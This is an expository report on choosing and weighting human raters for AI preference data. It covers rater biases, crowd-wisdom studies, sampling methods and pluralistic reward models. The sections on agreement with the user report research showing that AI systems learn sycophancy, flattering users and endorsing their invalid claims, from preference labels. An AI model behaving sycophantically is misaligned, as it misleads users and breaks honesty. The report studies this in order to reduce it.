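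There is less evidence about confident tone. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) states its finding in its title. If speakers of several languages share this tendency, hiring speakers of more languages is unlikely to remove it. But relying on a confident answer is different from preferring it in a comparison. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) describes more relevant earlier research, in which people sometimes chose a convincingly written answer that agreed with the user over a correct one. A rater who knows the right dose of paracetamol is less likely to be misled by a convincing answer that gets it wrong, so a panel would gain more from knowledge of the subject than from variety in general.

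### Agreement with the user

AI systems often tell users what they want to hear, which researchers call sycophancy, and preference labels may be partly the cause. The same earlier research found that matching the user's views was among the best predictors of which answers people preferred in HH-RLHF, Anthropic's 2022 dataset.

*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) examines this more closely in three datasets. An AI grader rated each answer on a seven-step scale from strongly challenging the user's claim to explicitly endorsing it. The grader also judged whether the claim was valid, because agreeing with a valid claim is not a fault. The last column of the table covers invalid claims about morals or relationships.

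| Dataset | Preferred answer more agreeable | Equally agreeable | Less agreeable | Gap, all claims | Gap, invalid moral claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 | −2.3 |

The overall lean towards agreeing with users is fairly weak, and Bhattacharjee and colleagues find that much of it comes from cases where agreement was appropriate. The exception is Chatbot Arena, whose voters strongly favoured answers that endorsed users' invalid moral claims.

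The Community Alignment result is the most encouraging one for a varied panel. The dataset's raters came from five countries, and its designers set out to capture diverse values. Ties explain only part of the smaller gap. Without them, the preferred answer was the more agreeable one 52% of the time in Community Alignment and 59% in each of the other two datasets. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that more representative pools of raters might better capture people's dislike of undeserved agreement.

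But the datasets also differ in their prompts, answers and instructions. Anthropic's crowdworkers chose the more helpful answer as if they had written the request, Chatbot Arena's voters judged answers to their own questions, and Community Alignment's raters compared four answers at a time. Any of these differences could explain the smaller gap. A fair test would give the same pairs and instructions to a varied panel and a uniform one.

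Training can amplify even a weak lean. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) traces how a bias in comparison data can pass into the reward model and then grow in the trained system. A reward model that learned only the lean in HH-RLHF, ignoring ties, would score the more agreeable answer about 0.35 higher. In the idealised training described earlier, with β = 5, that difference would multiply the odds of the agreeable answer by almost six.

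Some of the labels may be mistakes. *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions* (2025) used a statistical method to find labels in Anthropic's dataset that seemed to reflect length or sycophancy. Four people, two of them authors, then judged the answers again without seeing the original labels. The paper concludes that such biases are not uncommon, but notes that people interpret "helpful" differently, so a reversed choice doesn't always mean the first rater was wrong.

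### Order, instructions and working conditions

Raters may also favour an answer because of where it appears. In *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024), human raters preferred the second answer by 5.1 percentage points. They may have remembered it better, or stronger models may have written more of the second answers. Coming first can also help an answer. In 2009, the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange stopped listing equally rated answers by date and began to shuffle them. *Quantifying the Impact of Cognitive Biases in Question-Answering Systems* (2019) found that older answers were up to 30% more likely to be chosen when they came first than when the order was random.

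Shuffling the answers is a better way to fix this than hiring different people, which is unreliable. In the model of shared errors, a preference for second answers adds to b if the developer compares two AI systems and always puts the same system's answers second. If the developer shuffles the answers but shows all raters the same order on each pair, the preference becomes a common error that raises ρ. If the developer shuffles them separately for each rater, the preference becomes a private error, which averaging reduces.

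Instructions can remove shared errors or create them. The instructions in *MetaFaith* (2025), a paper about how AI systems express uncertainty, tell raters not to let the order or length of the answers influence them. If raters can follow that advice, it helps the whole panel. But a misleading instruction also affects the whole panel, as with the coders who put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as a crime series. People from twenty countries who all read that "helpful" means "thorough" will probably all favour longer answers. The developer has to rewrite the instruction to remove that error.

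Working conditions could have a similar effect. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) proposes that prolonged strain may change which answers raters reward, whether or not those answers agree with the user. The paper includes a plan for testing this hypothesis but does not measure the effect. If the hypothesis is right, a diverse panel working the same exhausting shifts would still share the error, and shortening the shifts would reduce it more than recruiting different raters.

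### Raters who use AI tools

Raters on a panel can lose much of their independence if they all consult similar AI systems. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025), 410 annotators made more than 7,000 annotations on subjective tasks, some with suggestions from an AI model and some without. The suggestions didn't make the annotators faster, but they made them more confident and moved their labels towards the model's distribution of labels. The model then appeared much more accurate when evaluated against the assisted labels than against the unassisted ones.

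Raters who use AI tools may also pick up the tools' biases. *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026) compared AI judges with people on long answers to questions. OpenAI's GPT-4o disagreed with the human choice in 419 cases, and in 248 of them it chose a longer answer where the person preferred a concise one. Raters who followed its advice would have chosen long answers more often than they did on their own.

Giving raters different AI tools seems unlikely to make their errors much more independent. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, nine AI judges from seven companies had an average error correlation of 0.39 on the main test and counted as only 2.2 independent votes. Their majority vote was right 72% of the time, compared with about 94% if their errors had been independent. The three most similar pairs each combined models from different companies, and the most similar pair was Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5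 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Keeping only the best judge from each company lowered the number of independent votes to 1.9. These are older models, so the exact figures may have changed.

The choice of people may matter a little more. *Bias in the Loop* (2025) studied annotators who corrected labels that an AI system had already filled in. Those who liked AI less were more accurate overall, because they corrected more of its mistakes. Bonus payments for the best performers made no meaningful difference. More than half of the annotators never took the survey about attitudes, and the task had objectively correct answers, so the result may not extend to preferences. Still, a recruiter who can't keep raters from using AI tools has some reason to include people who distrust AI.

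## Choosing raters by background, by method and by record

Premise 5 is that recruiting different people produces prediction diversity. "Different" usually refers to demographics such as age, sex or country. People can also differ in how they reason, which researchers call cognitive diversity. This covers what they know, which details they notice and how far they trust a first impression. Prediction diversity, the term in the theorem, is the spread of people's final judgments. The premise assumes that demographic differences lead to different reasoning, and that different reasoning leads to different judgments.

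An application form can record a rater's demographics, but it can't show how that person will reason about a given pair of answers. A developer can influence that reasoning through instructions. Prediction diversity can be measured only after several people have judged the same items. *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation* (2025) compares demographic details, a written description of a rater's values, and a few of the rater's past ratings as ways to predict that rater's labels. Demographic details are by far the cheapest to collect, so it matters how well they predict the labels.

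### Crowds of eight

*Demographically diverse crowds are typically not much wiser than homogeneous crowds* (De Oliveira and Nisbett, 2018) reports simulations and seven survey studies that tested whether a socially mixed crowd makes better numerical judgments. The tasks included predicting the points in a football game against a rival, votes for presidential candidates, opinions on political statements and ratings of two dozen books, according to the University of Michigan's *Diversity only marginally boosts accuracy of group's predictions* (2018). The researchers averaged the estimates of eight people at a time and compared mixed crowds with uniform ones. Predicting opinions and book ratings is much more like preference labelling than guessing the weight of an ox is.

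De Oliveira and Nisbett identify three conditions a small mixed crowd must meet to be more accurate than a homogeneous one. People's social identity must predict their judgments, the effect can't be small, and the groups' averages must fall on opposite sides of the true value.

The size of the effect matters a great deal, as an example shows. Suppose the target is 60, and younger raters' average estimate is as far below it as older raters' average is above it. Within each age group, individual estimates have a standard deviation of 20. With eight raters whose deviations are uncorrelated, this scatter adds 400/8 = 50 to the expected squared error, whatever the crowd's age mix. A crowd from one age group also has that group's bias, while the two groups' biases cancel in a crowd split equally between them.

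| Gap between the groups' averages | Expected error, one group | Expected error, half and half | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 points (0.2 standard deviations, a small effect) | 54 | 50 | 7% |
| 10 points (0.5, a moderate effect) | 75 | 50 | 33% |
| 16 points (0.8, a large effect) | 114 | 50 | 56% |

This is the best case for mixing. If the younger raters instead average 40 and the older ones 50, the mixed crowd has an expected error of 275, compared with 150 for a crowd of older raters alone. Mixing can also do worse when the averages fall on opposite sides of the target. With averages of 55 and 80, the mixed crowd centres on 67.5, which is further from 60 than the younger raters' average. An equal mix beats the better group only if the averages fall on opposite sides of the target and the worse one is less than three times as far from it as the better one.

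De Oliveira and Nisbett found that real tasks rarely meet the three conditions. Mixed crowds could be more accurate, but typically "by a very small margin", apparently because people in the same social group already disagree a lot. De Oliveira said in the University of Michigan announcement that "not all women think alike, not all liberals think alike". A crowd drawn from one social group can therefore have plenty of prediction diversity.

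### Identical twins and strangers

A paper on twins seems at first to contradict this. *Genetically-diverse crowds are wiser* (Barneron, Yaniv and colleagues, 2024) reports two studies with 602 participants, in which twins separately estimated how many sweets were in each of nine jars. The researchers averaged each twin's estimates with their co-twin's, and then with those of each unrelated participant of the same twin type, so the same people appeared in both the related and the unrelated pairs.

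The unrelated pairs were more accurate than pairs of identical twins by 0.11 standard deviations in both studies. The unrelated pairs' estimates were further apart, less correlated and more likely to fall on either side of the true number. Neither study found that unrelated pairs had a significant advantage over fraternal twins, who share about half of their genetic variation. The difference was 0.06 in the first study and −0.09 in the second for same-sex fraternal twins, and −0.02 in both for brother–sister twins.

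Barneron and colleagues conclude that genetic diversity makes crowds wiser, but the evidence for a genetic effect is less solid than their title suggests. After they matched pairs by sex, the difference between identical and fraternal twins was significant in the second study but not in the first. In the second study, half of the contrast came from fraternal twins doing slightly better with their own co-twin than with a stranger, which a benefit from genetic diversity can't explain.

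Even if the effect is real, it offers little help in choosing raters. A brother and sister of the same age who grew up in the same home were different enough to get the full benefit of averaging, and any two strangers are likely to be at least as different, regardless of the background they report. The participants were also children and teenagers guessing quantities, so we can't tell from the study whether upbringing matters more when people judge a chatbot's advice.

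Demographic diversity may help more when people interact. *Hidden figures*, a paper on diversity in science, describes an experiment by Levine and colleagues in which people traded fictional assets online. They knew whether their market was ethnically mixed but couldn't tell who had made which offer. Prices in mixed markets fitted the assets' true values 58% better, and traders there were less likely to accept inflated offers. One explanation is that people trust others too readily when they think everyone is like them. Raters who label alone can't gain from this because they don't rely on each other's judgments.

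### How well demographics predict ratings of AI answers

Preferences about AI answers might depend on background more than guesses about sweets do. But two groups can differ on average even when knowing a person's group barely helps predict that person's answer. Suppose 60% of younger raters and 50% of older raters call a reply unsafe, and the two groups are equally large. With thousands of raters, this gap would be easy to detect statistically, but it would account for only 0.0025 of the votes' total variance of 0.2475, or about 1%. Someone guessing each person's vote could do no better than always guessing "unsafe", which would be right 55% of the time, even if they knew each person's age group.

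The gap matters more for a large panel than for a small one. If the target is the overall share, 55%, a panel of younger raters has a squared bias of 0.0025. With five independent raters, chance variation in their votes adds 0.048, about 19 times as much. With 500 raters, it adds only 0.0005, and bias becomes the larger source of error.

*Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) tested how well personal information predicts ratings in PRISM, the dataset with the inconsistent greeting scores. The study used 1,396 participants' ratings of 29,347 replies from 21 AI models. A basic model that treated everyone alike correctly ordered 65.8% of held-out pairs of replies. The table shows how much each change to that model helped.

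| Change | Effect on accuracy, percentage points |
|---|---|
| Add demographics and experience with AI | −0.55 |
| Add the person's stated priorities (such as safety or creativity), linked to features of the text | −0.23 |
| Add weights learned from the person's other ratings | −0.02 |
| Add the person's written comments on other conversations | +0.13 |
| Use a more flexible model that still treats everyone alike | +1.11 |

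Extra information can lower accuracy because a model may learn chance patterns in one set of people that don't hold for the next. The comparison shows that knowing everything on PRISM's demographic form would not have helped a recruiter predict which reply a given person would prefer, though it doesn't rule out that background affects preferences.

Chen and colleagues found that people differed in stable ways, above all in how much they rewarded length. If those differences follow a bell curve, about one participant in eleven gave higher marks to shorter replies, other things being equal. A developer worried about the shared bias towards length would want to find these people, but the estimates for individuals were too noisy to identify them, partly because participants had a median of only six conversations. When the researchers split each person's conversations in half and estimated the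 same tastes from each half, the two sets of estimates had an average correlation of 0.02.

It may be simpler to ask raters what they prefer. Participants who had requested shorter replies in other conversations gave length less weight, and their general priorities didn't predict this. But the effect was modest. A one-standard-deviation increase in such requests lowered the average reward for length, 5.56 rating points, by only 0.78, so most people who ask for brevity probably still favour longer replies when they rate them.

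A follow-up experiment suggests that shared preferences matter more than individual ones. In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) brought back 530 PRISM participants from 52 countries after two years to chat with four AI models without knowing which was which. The researchers had trained one model on everyone's pooled ratings and another to adapt to each participant's own ratings. Participants preferred both to a generic model, but the individual version was only marginally better than the pooled one. The fourth model received a written description of the user. Adding a summary of the person's preferences to a description with only demographics made little difference, but neither description worked as well as training, so this comparison is weak evidence about demographics.

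*Exploring Human Perceptions of AI Responses* (2025) reports a similar pattern in safety judgments. People preferred answers revised to reduce harm over the harmful originals 66.8% of the time, with no significant evidence that location, language or experience changed that overall preference. The paper also reports that people who had never worked as annotators were 30% less likely to choose the revised answers, which is hard to reconcile with its conclusion about experience. If the 30% difference holds up, hiring only experienced annotators may select for people who prefer the revised answers, as well as for skill.

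PRISM gives each conversation to a single person, so it can't show directly how much two people disagree about the same reply. DICES, a collection of conversations that people rated for safety, is better suited to that. In one part of it, 104 raters all judged the same 350 conversations, which *GRASP* (2023) explains allows researchers to compare disagreement within and between demographic groups. But *DICES Dataset* (2023), which introduced the collection, warns that more work is needed to distinguish sincere differences in belief from rater error, poor task design and low-quality items, so a gap between two groups could come from any of these.

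Past labels may be more informative on divisive material. *Modeling Human Perspectives with Socio-Demographic Representations* (2026) cites work by Kanclerz and colleagues in which a few of a person's labels on highly controversial texts predicted their other labels significantly better than a general model did. This differs from the PRISM result, perhaps because the texts were chosen to divide people. A recruiter who wants raters with different views on such material could have applicants label a few such texts and compare their answers.

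### When all the answers are alike

Prediction diversity also depends on the answers raters choose between. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of someone who tells a chatbot, "I'm struggling with a loss." Some users would like a reply that draws on their faith, and others would like a secular one. If all the candidate answers are secular, a religious rater and an atheist may well choose the same one. If every rater does, the panel's prediction diversity is 0, however carefully the recruiter chose its members.

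The researchers surveyed 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 everyday prompts and chose among four answers, three of which the researchers had prepared to reflect different values. One set might contrast traditional with secular values, and another security with self-expression. In every country, most people's choices averaged near the middle, but a substantial share leaned clearly in each direction. Most of the range of values exists within each country, so hiring one person from each would be a poor way to cover it.

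The 21 AI models they tested covered much less of it. Their English answers leaned towards secular and self-expressive values and matched only 41% of the people surveyed. On average, a set of four answers from the same model included a traditional one just 15% of the time. This rose to 60% when the researchers asked a model for four responses "that represent diverse values".

Community Alignment, the dataset that showed the smallest lean towards agreeing with the user, was built by varying the answers that raters judged. A developer who wants to learn about differences in values will probably get more from varying the answers than from varying the raters, at least until the answers differ enough for people to disagree about them. The technique has no such advantage for a factual question such as the right dose of paracetamol, where more disagreement would only mean more wrong votes.

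### Asking raters to think differently

If background is a poor guide to how people reason, a developer can try to change how they reason. Keck and Tang (2020), in *Enhancing the Wisdom of the Crowd With Cognitive-Process Diversity*, did this with instructions. In their first study, 152 people estimated the dates of 40 historical events. Keck and Tang told one group to rely entirely on intuition and gave them seven seconds per question. They told another to think carefully about their reasons and ignore gut instincts, with no time limit. A control group also had no time limit and received no instructions about how to think.

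Keck and Tang then repeatedly picked two people at random and measured the correlation between their errors across the questions. The average correlation was 0.18 for two analytical thinkers, 0.07 for two intuitive ones and 0.16 for two people from the control group. For one intuitive and one analytical thinker it was −0.03.

The correlation formula leaves open whether a recruiter can lower ρ at all. A panel with two raters of each kind has six pairs, four of them mixed. These figures give it an average correlation of (4 × −0.03 + 0.18 + 0.07)/6, or about 0.02, compared with 0.16 for four people from the control group. On this task at least, a recruiter can therefore remove most of the correlation without hiring different people.

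The researchers repeated the experiment with forecasts for the 2018 football World Cup and with guesses of people's weight from photographs. The table compares the average error of control crowds with that of crowds drawn half from the intuitive group and half from the analytical group.

| Task | Crowds of 2 | Crowds of 5 | Largest crowds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dates of events (years) | 144 → 141 (−2%) | 110 → 99 (−10%) | 79 → 52 (−33%), 48 people |
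| World Cup forecasts (percentage points from the betting odds) | 16.8 → 13.9 (−17%) | 16.1 → 12.1 (−25%) | 15.7 → 10.5 (−33%), 31 people |
| Weight from a photograph (pounds) | 31.2 → 24.8 (−21%) | 29.8 → 22.5 (−25%) | 28.8 → 19.8 (−31%), 30 people |

In all three studies, the benefit grew with the size of the crowd, as the correlation formula predicts. For the dates, the benefit was negligible with two people and uncertain with five, because the margins of error of the two averages overlap widely. For the other two tasks, even a crowd of two benefited a good deal.

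The photograph study, which had 3,695 participants, shows how much depends on the task. Intuitive crowds of 30 missed the true weight by 33.5 pounds on average, and analytical ones by 27.2. If the two kinds of crowd had always erred in the same direction, a mixed crowd would have missed by about 30. It missed by 19.8, so intuition and analysis must often have led people to opposite sides of the true weight. Keck and Tang acknowledge that they have no direct evidence of how people's thinking differed, which makes it hard to predict where else this would happen.

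For AI answers, the method looks most promising when raters estimate a number, such as the percentage of readers who would prefer a poem. Some raters could give a first impression while others think through how different readers would react. The method is less suitable for votes on which answer is correct, because wrong votes can't offset each other. It could still help a majority vote if quick and careful voters err on different comparisons, but not if the quick voters are simply worse. Keck and Tang warn against adding intuitive judgments where these are much less accurate, as in formal logic. A rater with seven seconds to check a drug dose, for example, would mostly be guessing.

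Raters who get different instructions also have to be answering the same question. Telling some raters to react quickly and others to reflect may be fine, but telling some to reward brevity and others to reward detail would give them different targets.

### The best few judges

A recruiter can also ignore diversity and hire the people who have been most accurate so far. Mannes, Soll and Larrick tested this in *The Wisdom of Small Crowds*, using 40 sets of laboratory estimates from nearly 1,400 participants and about 28,000 forecasts by professional economists. They ranked the judges by past accuracy, either on their whole record or only on the latest question, and averaged the estimates of the top few. In the table, 1 is the error of the average judge, and the figures for "the top few" are averages over groups of two to ten judges.

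| Strategy | Laboratory estimates | Economists' forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Best judge on the latest question | 0.88 | 0.85 |
| Best judge on the whole record | 0.75 | 0.90 |
| Average of everyone | 0.63 | 0.79 |
| Top few on the latest question | 0.66 | 0.74 |
| Top few on the whole record | 0.58 | 0.76 |

The top few judges were clearly better than any single "best" judge and about as good as the whole group, sometimes slightly better. Since the whole group often had dozens of people, this is the strongest evidence so far for premise 6, that a few raters are enough. But it only supports using a few accurate raters, because Mannes and colleagues did not select the judges for being different from each other.

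The best judge is hard to identify, which is one reason to hire several. In early 2006 the *Wall Street Journal* named Sung Won Sohn the most accurate of its panel of roughly 50 economists over the previous six months. In the next six months Sohn ranked 34th for economic growth and 32nd for inflation. Picking several forecasters with good records limits the harm if one of them was only lucky.

A recruiter can also pick too few raters. In another experiment by Mannes and colleagues, students used 11 economists' forecasts to predict interest rates. When they could combine any number of forecasts, they most often chose two. Always averaging the forecasts of the two economists who were most accurate in the previous round would have given an average error of 0.51, slightly worse than the 0.48 from averaging all 11. Averaging the top three would have given 0.47, and the top six 0.46.

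The method needs a record that predicts future accuracy, and Mannes and colleagues admit that this is often costly or hard to get. For raters, building such a record requires reference questions with trusted answers. Suppose one applicant gets 80% of such questions right in the long run and another gets 70%. On a test of 20 questions, the better applicant scores higher only about 77% of the time, counting a tie as half a win. With 100 questions, this rises to about 95%. A short test can therefore screen out careless applicants but can't reliably rank the good ones.

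In principle, a developer could use the same record to choose raters whose errors are least correlated. Barneron and colleagues describe this strategy and note that a small panel of fairly independent judges can beat a larger panel of similar ones. But it requires much more data. With 40 reference questions, the estimated correlation between two raters has a standard error of about 0.16, so a pair whose true correlation is 0.16 is hard to distinguish from a pair whose errors are unrelated. Twenty applicants form 190 pairs, and many of the pairs that seem most independent will seem so only by chance.

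### Matching the criterion to the task

Whether to choose raters by background, method or record depends on what they are meant to supply. The table lists the jobs that Coyne distinguished, with separate rows for the two ways of supplying evidence about a community.

| What raters supply | Background | Method | Record |
|---|---|---|---|
| The designers' judgment | Little use | Possible for numerical estimates | Agreement with the designers' labels |
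| Facts | Only where it brings relevant knowledge | Mostly careful checking | Accuracy on verified answers |
| Predictions of what a community thinks | Weak guide to accuracy | Mix of intuition and analysis worth testing | Accuracy against a large sample |
| Their own reactions | Needed to match the community | Same instructions for everyone | Only to check care and consistency |
| A decision on the public's behalf | Needed for a fair selection | Up to each member | No test of accuracy applies |

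People's backgrounds sometimes give them relevant knowledge. A nurse from Brazil may know that a medicine has a different name there, and a native speaker may catch an insult that others miss. Recruiters can usually test for this knowledge directly, so that they don't hire people who share the background but lack the knowledge, or reject people who acquired it some other way.

Whether to choose raters by their record depends most on whether they predict a community's reactions or report their own. A record of accurate predictions is a good reason to hire someone to estimate what percentage of people would find a joke offensive. If raters only report whether the joke offends them, selecting them by that record would remove those whose reactions are in the minority, as in the earlier example that ended with five offended raters.

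## Panels that stand for a population

A developer may want a varied panel because its users are varied. If the target is the share of a population that would prefer answer A, and raters report their own reactions, the panel works like an opinion poll and needs to resemble the population. Survey statisticians have good methods for building such a panel, and none of them involves choosing people for how much they differ from one another.

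### Random, stratified and quota samples

In a simple random sample, everyone on a list of the population has the same chance of selection. In a stratified sample, the recruiter divides the list into groups, called strata, and draws people at random from each. The stratification is proportionate if each group makes up the same share of the sample as it does of the population.

Suppose a population consists of two equally large groups. In one group 80% of people prefer answer A, and in the other 40% do, so the population share is 60%. A random sample of ten raters gives the right share on average, but any single sample may miss it. The standard error, which is the typical size of the miss, is √(0.6 × 0.4/10), or 15.5 percentage points. Some of this comes from an unlucky mix of people, since about a third of the time at least seven of the ten raters come from the same group. Drawing five from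 each group prevents that and gives a standard error of

√(¼ × 0.8 × 0.2/5 + ¼ × 0.4 × 0.6/5) = 14.1 points

This is a modest gain, equal to hiring two more raters at random. Stratifying can't do more because people within each group still disagree. With a gap of 10 points between the groups instead of 40, as in the earlier example of younger and older raters, the standard error would fall only from 15.73 to 15.65 points. But Kalton, Brick and Lê show in *Estimating components of design effects for use in sample design* that proportionate stratification of large groups never reduces precision, and that it helps more when the groups' averages are further apart.

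The theorem gives the same result as the survey formula here. The expected individual error is 0.24 for both panels, and stratifying raises the expected diversity from 0.216 to 0.220, so the collective error falls from 0.024 to 0.020.

Quota sampling copies the proportions of a stratified sample but skips the random draw. The recruiter takes whoever is available and willing until each group has enough members. In a survey about how people spend their time, for example, interviewers who work during the day will meet too many people without jobs, even if they fill their quotas for sex and age exactly (Ardilly, 2023, *Can we rely on non-probability sampling?*). The bias depends on how strongly people's chance of selection is correlated with their answers, and a larger sample doesn't reduce it. Quotas are safe only if the quota variables account for nearly everything that affects the answers.

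Raters usually sign up for paid work online, so even a balanced panel is normally a quota sample. People under 35 who label data for money may like different answers from people under 35 who don't, and a quota for age can't correct that difference.

Balancing can still reveal differences that a convenience sample would miss. For *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026) had 23,404 people in the United States and Britain compare 28 AI models. They recruited similar numbers for each of 22 groups, defined by country and by age, ethnicity or politics, and weighted the results to match census figures. On average, a model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic ones. One Mistral model ranked first among Americans under 35 and tenth among Britons over 54.

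All three researchers work for Prolific, the recruitment firm that supplied the participants, so they have an interest in showing that recruitment matters. Many of the lower-ranked models were also too close to separate, so some changes in rank are noise. But noise should affect ethnic and political groups about as much as age groups. A developer in these countries who can balance a panel on only one characteristic should probably choose age.

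### How a more diverse panel can reverse the label

Now suppose one group makes up 90% of the population and the other 10%. If 70% of the large group and 20% of the small group prefer A, the share of the whole population that prefers A is 0.9 × 70% + 0.1 × 20% = 65%.

A recruiter who wants as much difference as possible might hire half the panel from each group. The expected share of votes for A is then 45%. If the panel is large and the developer trains on the majority's choice, B will almost certainly become the preferred answer, although nearly two thirds of the population prefer A. The table compares four ways to build a panel of ten.

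| Panel of ten | Expected share for A | Standard error, points | Expected diversity | Expected collective error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random sample | 65% | 15.1 | 0.205 | 0.023 |
| Nine from the large group, one from the small | 65% | 14.3 | 0.207 | 0.021 |
| Five from each | 45% | 13.6 | 0.229 | 0.059 |
| Five from each, weighted | 65% | 18.5 | 0.193 | 0.034 |

The unweighted panel with five from each group has the highest diversity and also the highest collective error, nearly three times that of the proportionate panel. Its standard error is low, but standard error measures scatter around 45% rather than distance from 65%, and adding raters would only bring the result closer to 45%.

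Weighting corrects the bias. The developer divides each group's share of the population by its share of the panel, which gives a weight of 0.9/0.5 = 1.8 to each rater from the large group and 0.1/0.5 = 0.2 to each rater from the small one. The expected share is again 65%, but five people now carry 90% of the weight, so the estimate is less precise. A formula from the survey statistician Leslie Kish gives the approximate cost. If the weights average 1, the variance grows by the average of their squares:

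(1.8² + 0.2²)/2 = 1.64

Ten weighted raters are therefore equivalent to about 6.1 unweighted ones (10/1.64). Kalton and colleagues give the example of a country where 80% of people live in one region and 20% in the other. If a survey takes 1,000 people from each region, the factor is 1.36, and the 2,000 people count as 1,471 for national estimates. The formula assumes that the groups have the same average and spread, so it is only a guide when they differ as much as they do here.

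In *Aligning NLP Models with Target Population Perspectives using PAIR*, Eckman, Ma and colleagues (2025) tested weighting on training data for a model that detects offensive tweets. They simulated a population in which half the people take offence more readily than the other half. One training set had six labels per tweet from each half. Another had six from the less easily offended half and three from the more easily offended half. Their method, PAIR, copies those three labels so that each counts twice.

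The model trained on the unbalanced labels predicted probabilities further from the population's true shares, and this error grew as the two halves became more different. The model trained with the copied labels did about as well as the one trained on balanced labels. But all the models classified tweets as offensive or inoffensive with similar accuracy. A moderate bias changes the majority only on close votes, so weighting is most useful to a developer who keeps the vote shares.

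Copying labels also adds no information. With these weights, the nine original labels carry as much information as eight equally weighted ones, although the training file now contains twelve. The simulation favours the method, because only group membership made the two halves differ. Eckman and colleagues warn that weighting reduces bias only when the characteristics used to set the weights are correlated with the labels. In the PRISM data, demographics are only weakly linked to ratings of AI answers, which suggests that census weights alone may correct little of the bias.

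### Reasons to oversample a small group

A developer may still want more raters from a small group than its share of the population would justify, for example to learn what the group thinks. If a group makes up 10% of the population, a random panel of ten will include none of its members 35% of the time. *Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations for Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks* (2026) notes the same risk when researchers collect human labels uniformly at random. Even a national sample of 1,000 Americans contains too few Muslims or Korean Americans for reliable estimates, according to Pew Research Center's *When surveying small populations, some approaches are more inclusive than others*.

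Oversampling a small group only slightly reduces the precision of a large survey's overall estimates. Pew Research Center's *Oversampling is used to study small groups, not bias poll results* compares two of its polls from 2016. The March poll had 291 Hispanic respondents out of 2,254, and the June poll deliberately had 543 out of 2,245. Pew then weighted them back down to their 15% share of the population. By Kish's formula, this oversampling reduced the June poll's effective sample size for national estimates by about 100 respondents, while the standard error for Hispanics fell by about 27%. In a panel of ten, giving five seats to a small group would reduce overall precision much more, and five raters are still too few to measure the group's views well.

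Another reason is to protect people from harm. If only the people from the next town object to the joke about them, and they make up 5% of the population, 60% of random panels of ten would include none of them. A developer may decide that their objection should count for more than 5%. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) describes the choice between raising average welfare and protecting minorities as an old divide in the theory of collective choice. Xu and colleagues suggest that developers measure "minority regret", which is how much worse off a minority is than it would be with a system trained for that minority.

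Legitimacy is a separate reason for a panel to represent the population when raters have the authority to decide and not just to inform. A group with nobody on the panel can reasonably object to the procedure even if its votes wouldn't have changed the result. Xu and colleagues go further and argue that developers should preserve disagreement as an end in itself.

These are good reasons, but none of them comes from the diversity prediction theorem, which concerns only how far the panel's average is from the target. If the target is the population share, giving a minority's objection more weight than its share usually increases the collective error. A developer who does so deliberately has chosen a different target and has to defend that choice on moral or political grounds.

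### What a single reward loses

A perfectly representative panel doesn't help people whose preferences are lost when the developer fits one set of scores to everyone's labels. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with three equally common types of user. One type strongly favours long summaries, with personal scores of 4 for long, 1 for medium and 0 for short. Another strongly favours short summaries, with the long and short scores swapped. The third slightly prefers medium, scoring it 1 and the others 0.

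By the Bradley–Terry formula, medium summaries win 50.3% of their comparisons against either alternative, so a standard reward model ranks them first. Shirali and colleagues call this "mediocrity promotion". The score difference is only about 0.01, so in effect the model learns that length hardly matters, although two thirds of users care about it a great deal. The table shows how much each type of user would like the results of four policies.

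| Policy | Prefers long | Prefers short | Slightly prefers medium | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always short | 0 | 4 | 0 | 1.33 |
| Always medium | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| One length at random | 1.67 | 1.67 | 0.33 | 1.22 |
| Each user's favourite | 4 | 4 | 1 | 3.00 |

Giving each user their favourite length more than doubles the best average that any single length can achieve. If everyone must get the same length, the best choice depends on the developer's aim. Always writing short summaries (or always long ones) gives the highest average, while medium is best for whichever type of user fares worst. Shirali and colleagues argue for the average because they prove that, under weak conditions, only weighted sums of people's scores rank the answers the same way for every set of scores that fits the data. Anonymous labels aren't enough to determine that average, but they show that pairing each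 label with another from the same person is enough for a partial correction.

Reward models also do worse in practice where people differ. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) had 25 people judge each example in a set of answers to open-ended requests. Reward models' scores matched the human ratings less well on answers that people disagreed about, even when the answers were of similar overall quality.

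### Sets of reward models that reproduce the vote

Researchers have proposed several ways to preserve differences between raters. The 2026 survey by Halpern and colleagues describes separate reward models for different segments of the population, and methods that estimate a new user's tastes from a few choices. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) gives each answer an average score and a variance. Comparisons alone can't determine both, so it adds rough quality labels such as good, normal or bad. Other methods require a record of which rater gave each label, which public datasets often omit.

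In *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025) train a small ensemble of reward models and give each model a weight. Given two answers, A and B, each model in effect votes for the one it scores higher. The ensemble is pairwise calibrated if, on every pair, the weighted share of models that favour A (p̂) equals the share of people who prefer A (p). The calibration error is the average of (p̂ − p)² over all pairs. This is the expected collective error of a panel whose members are the reward models and whose target is the population share.

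Of the five raters who ranked three poems, three ranked them A, B, C and two ranked them B, C, A. An ensemble of two reward models, one for each ranking, reproduces their votes exactly with weights of 0.6 and 0.4, which one set of scores can't do.

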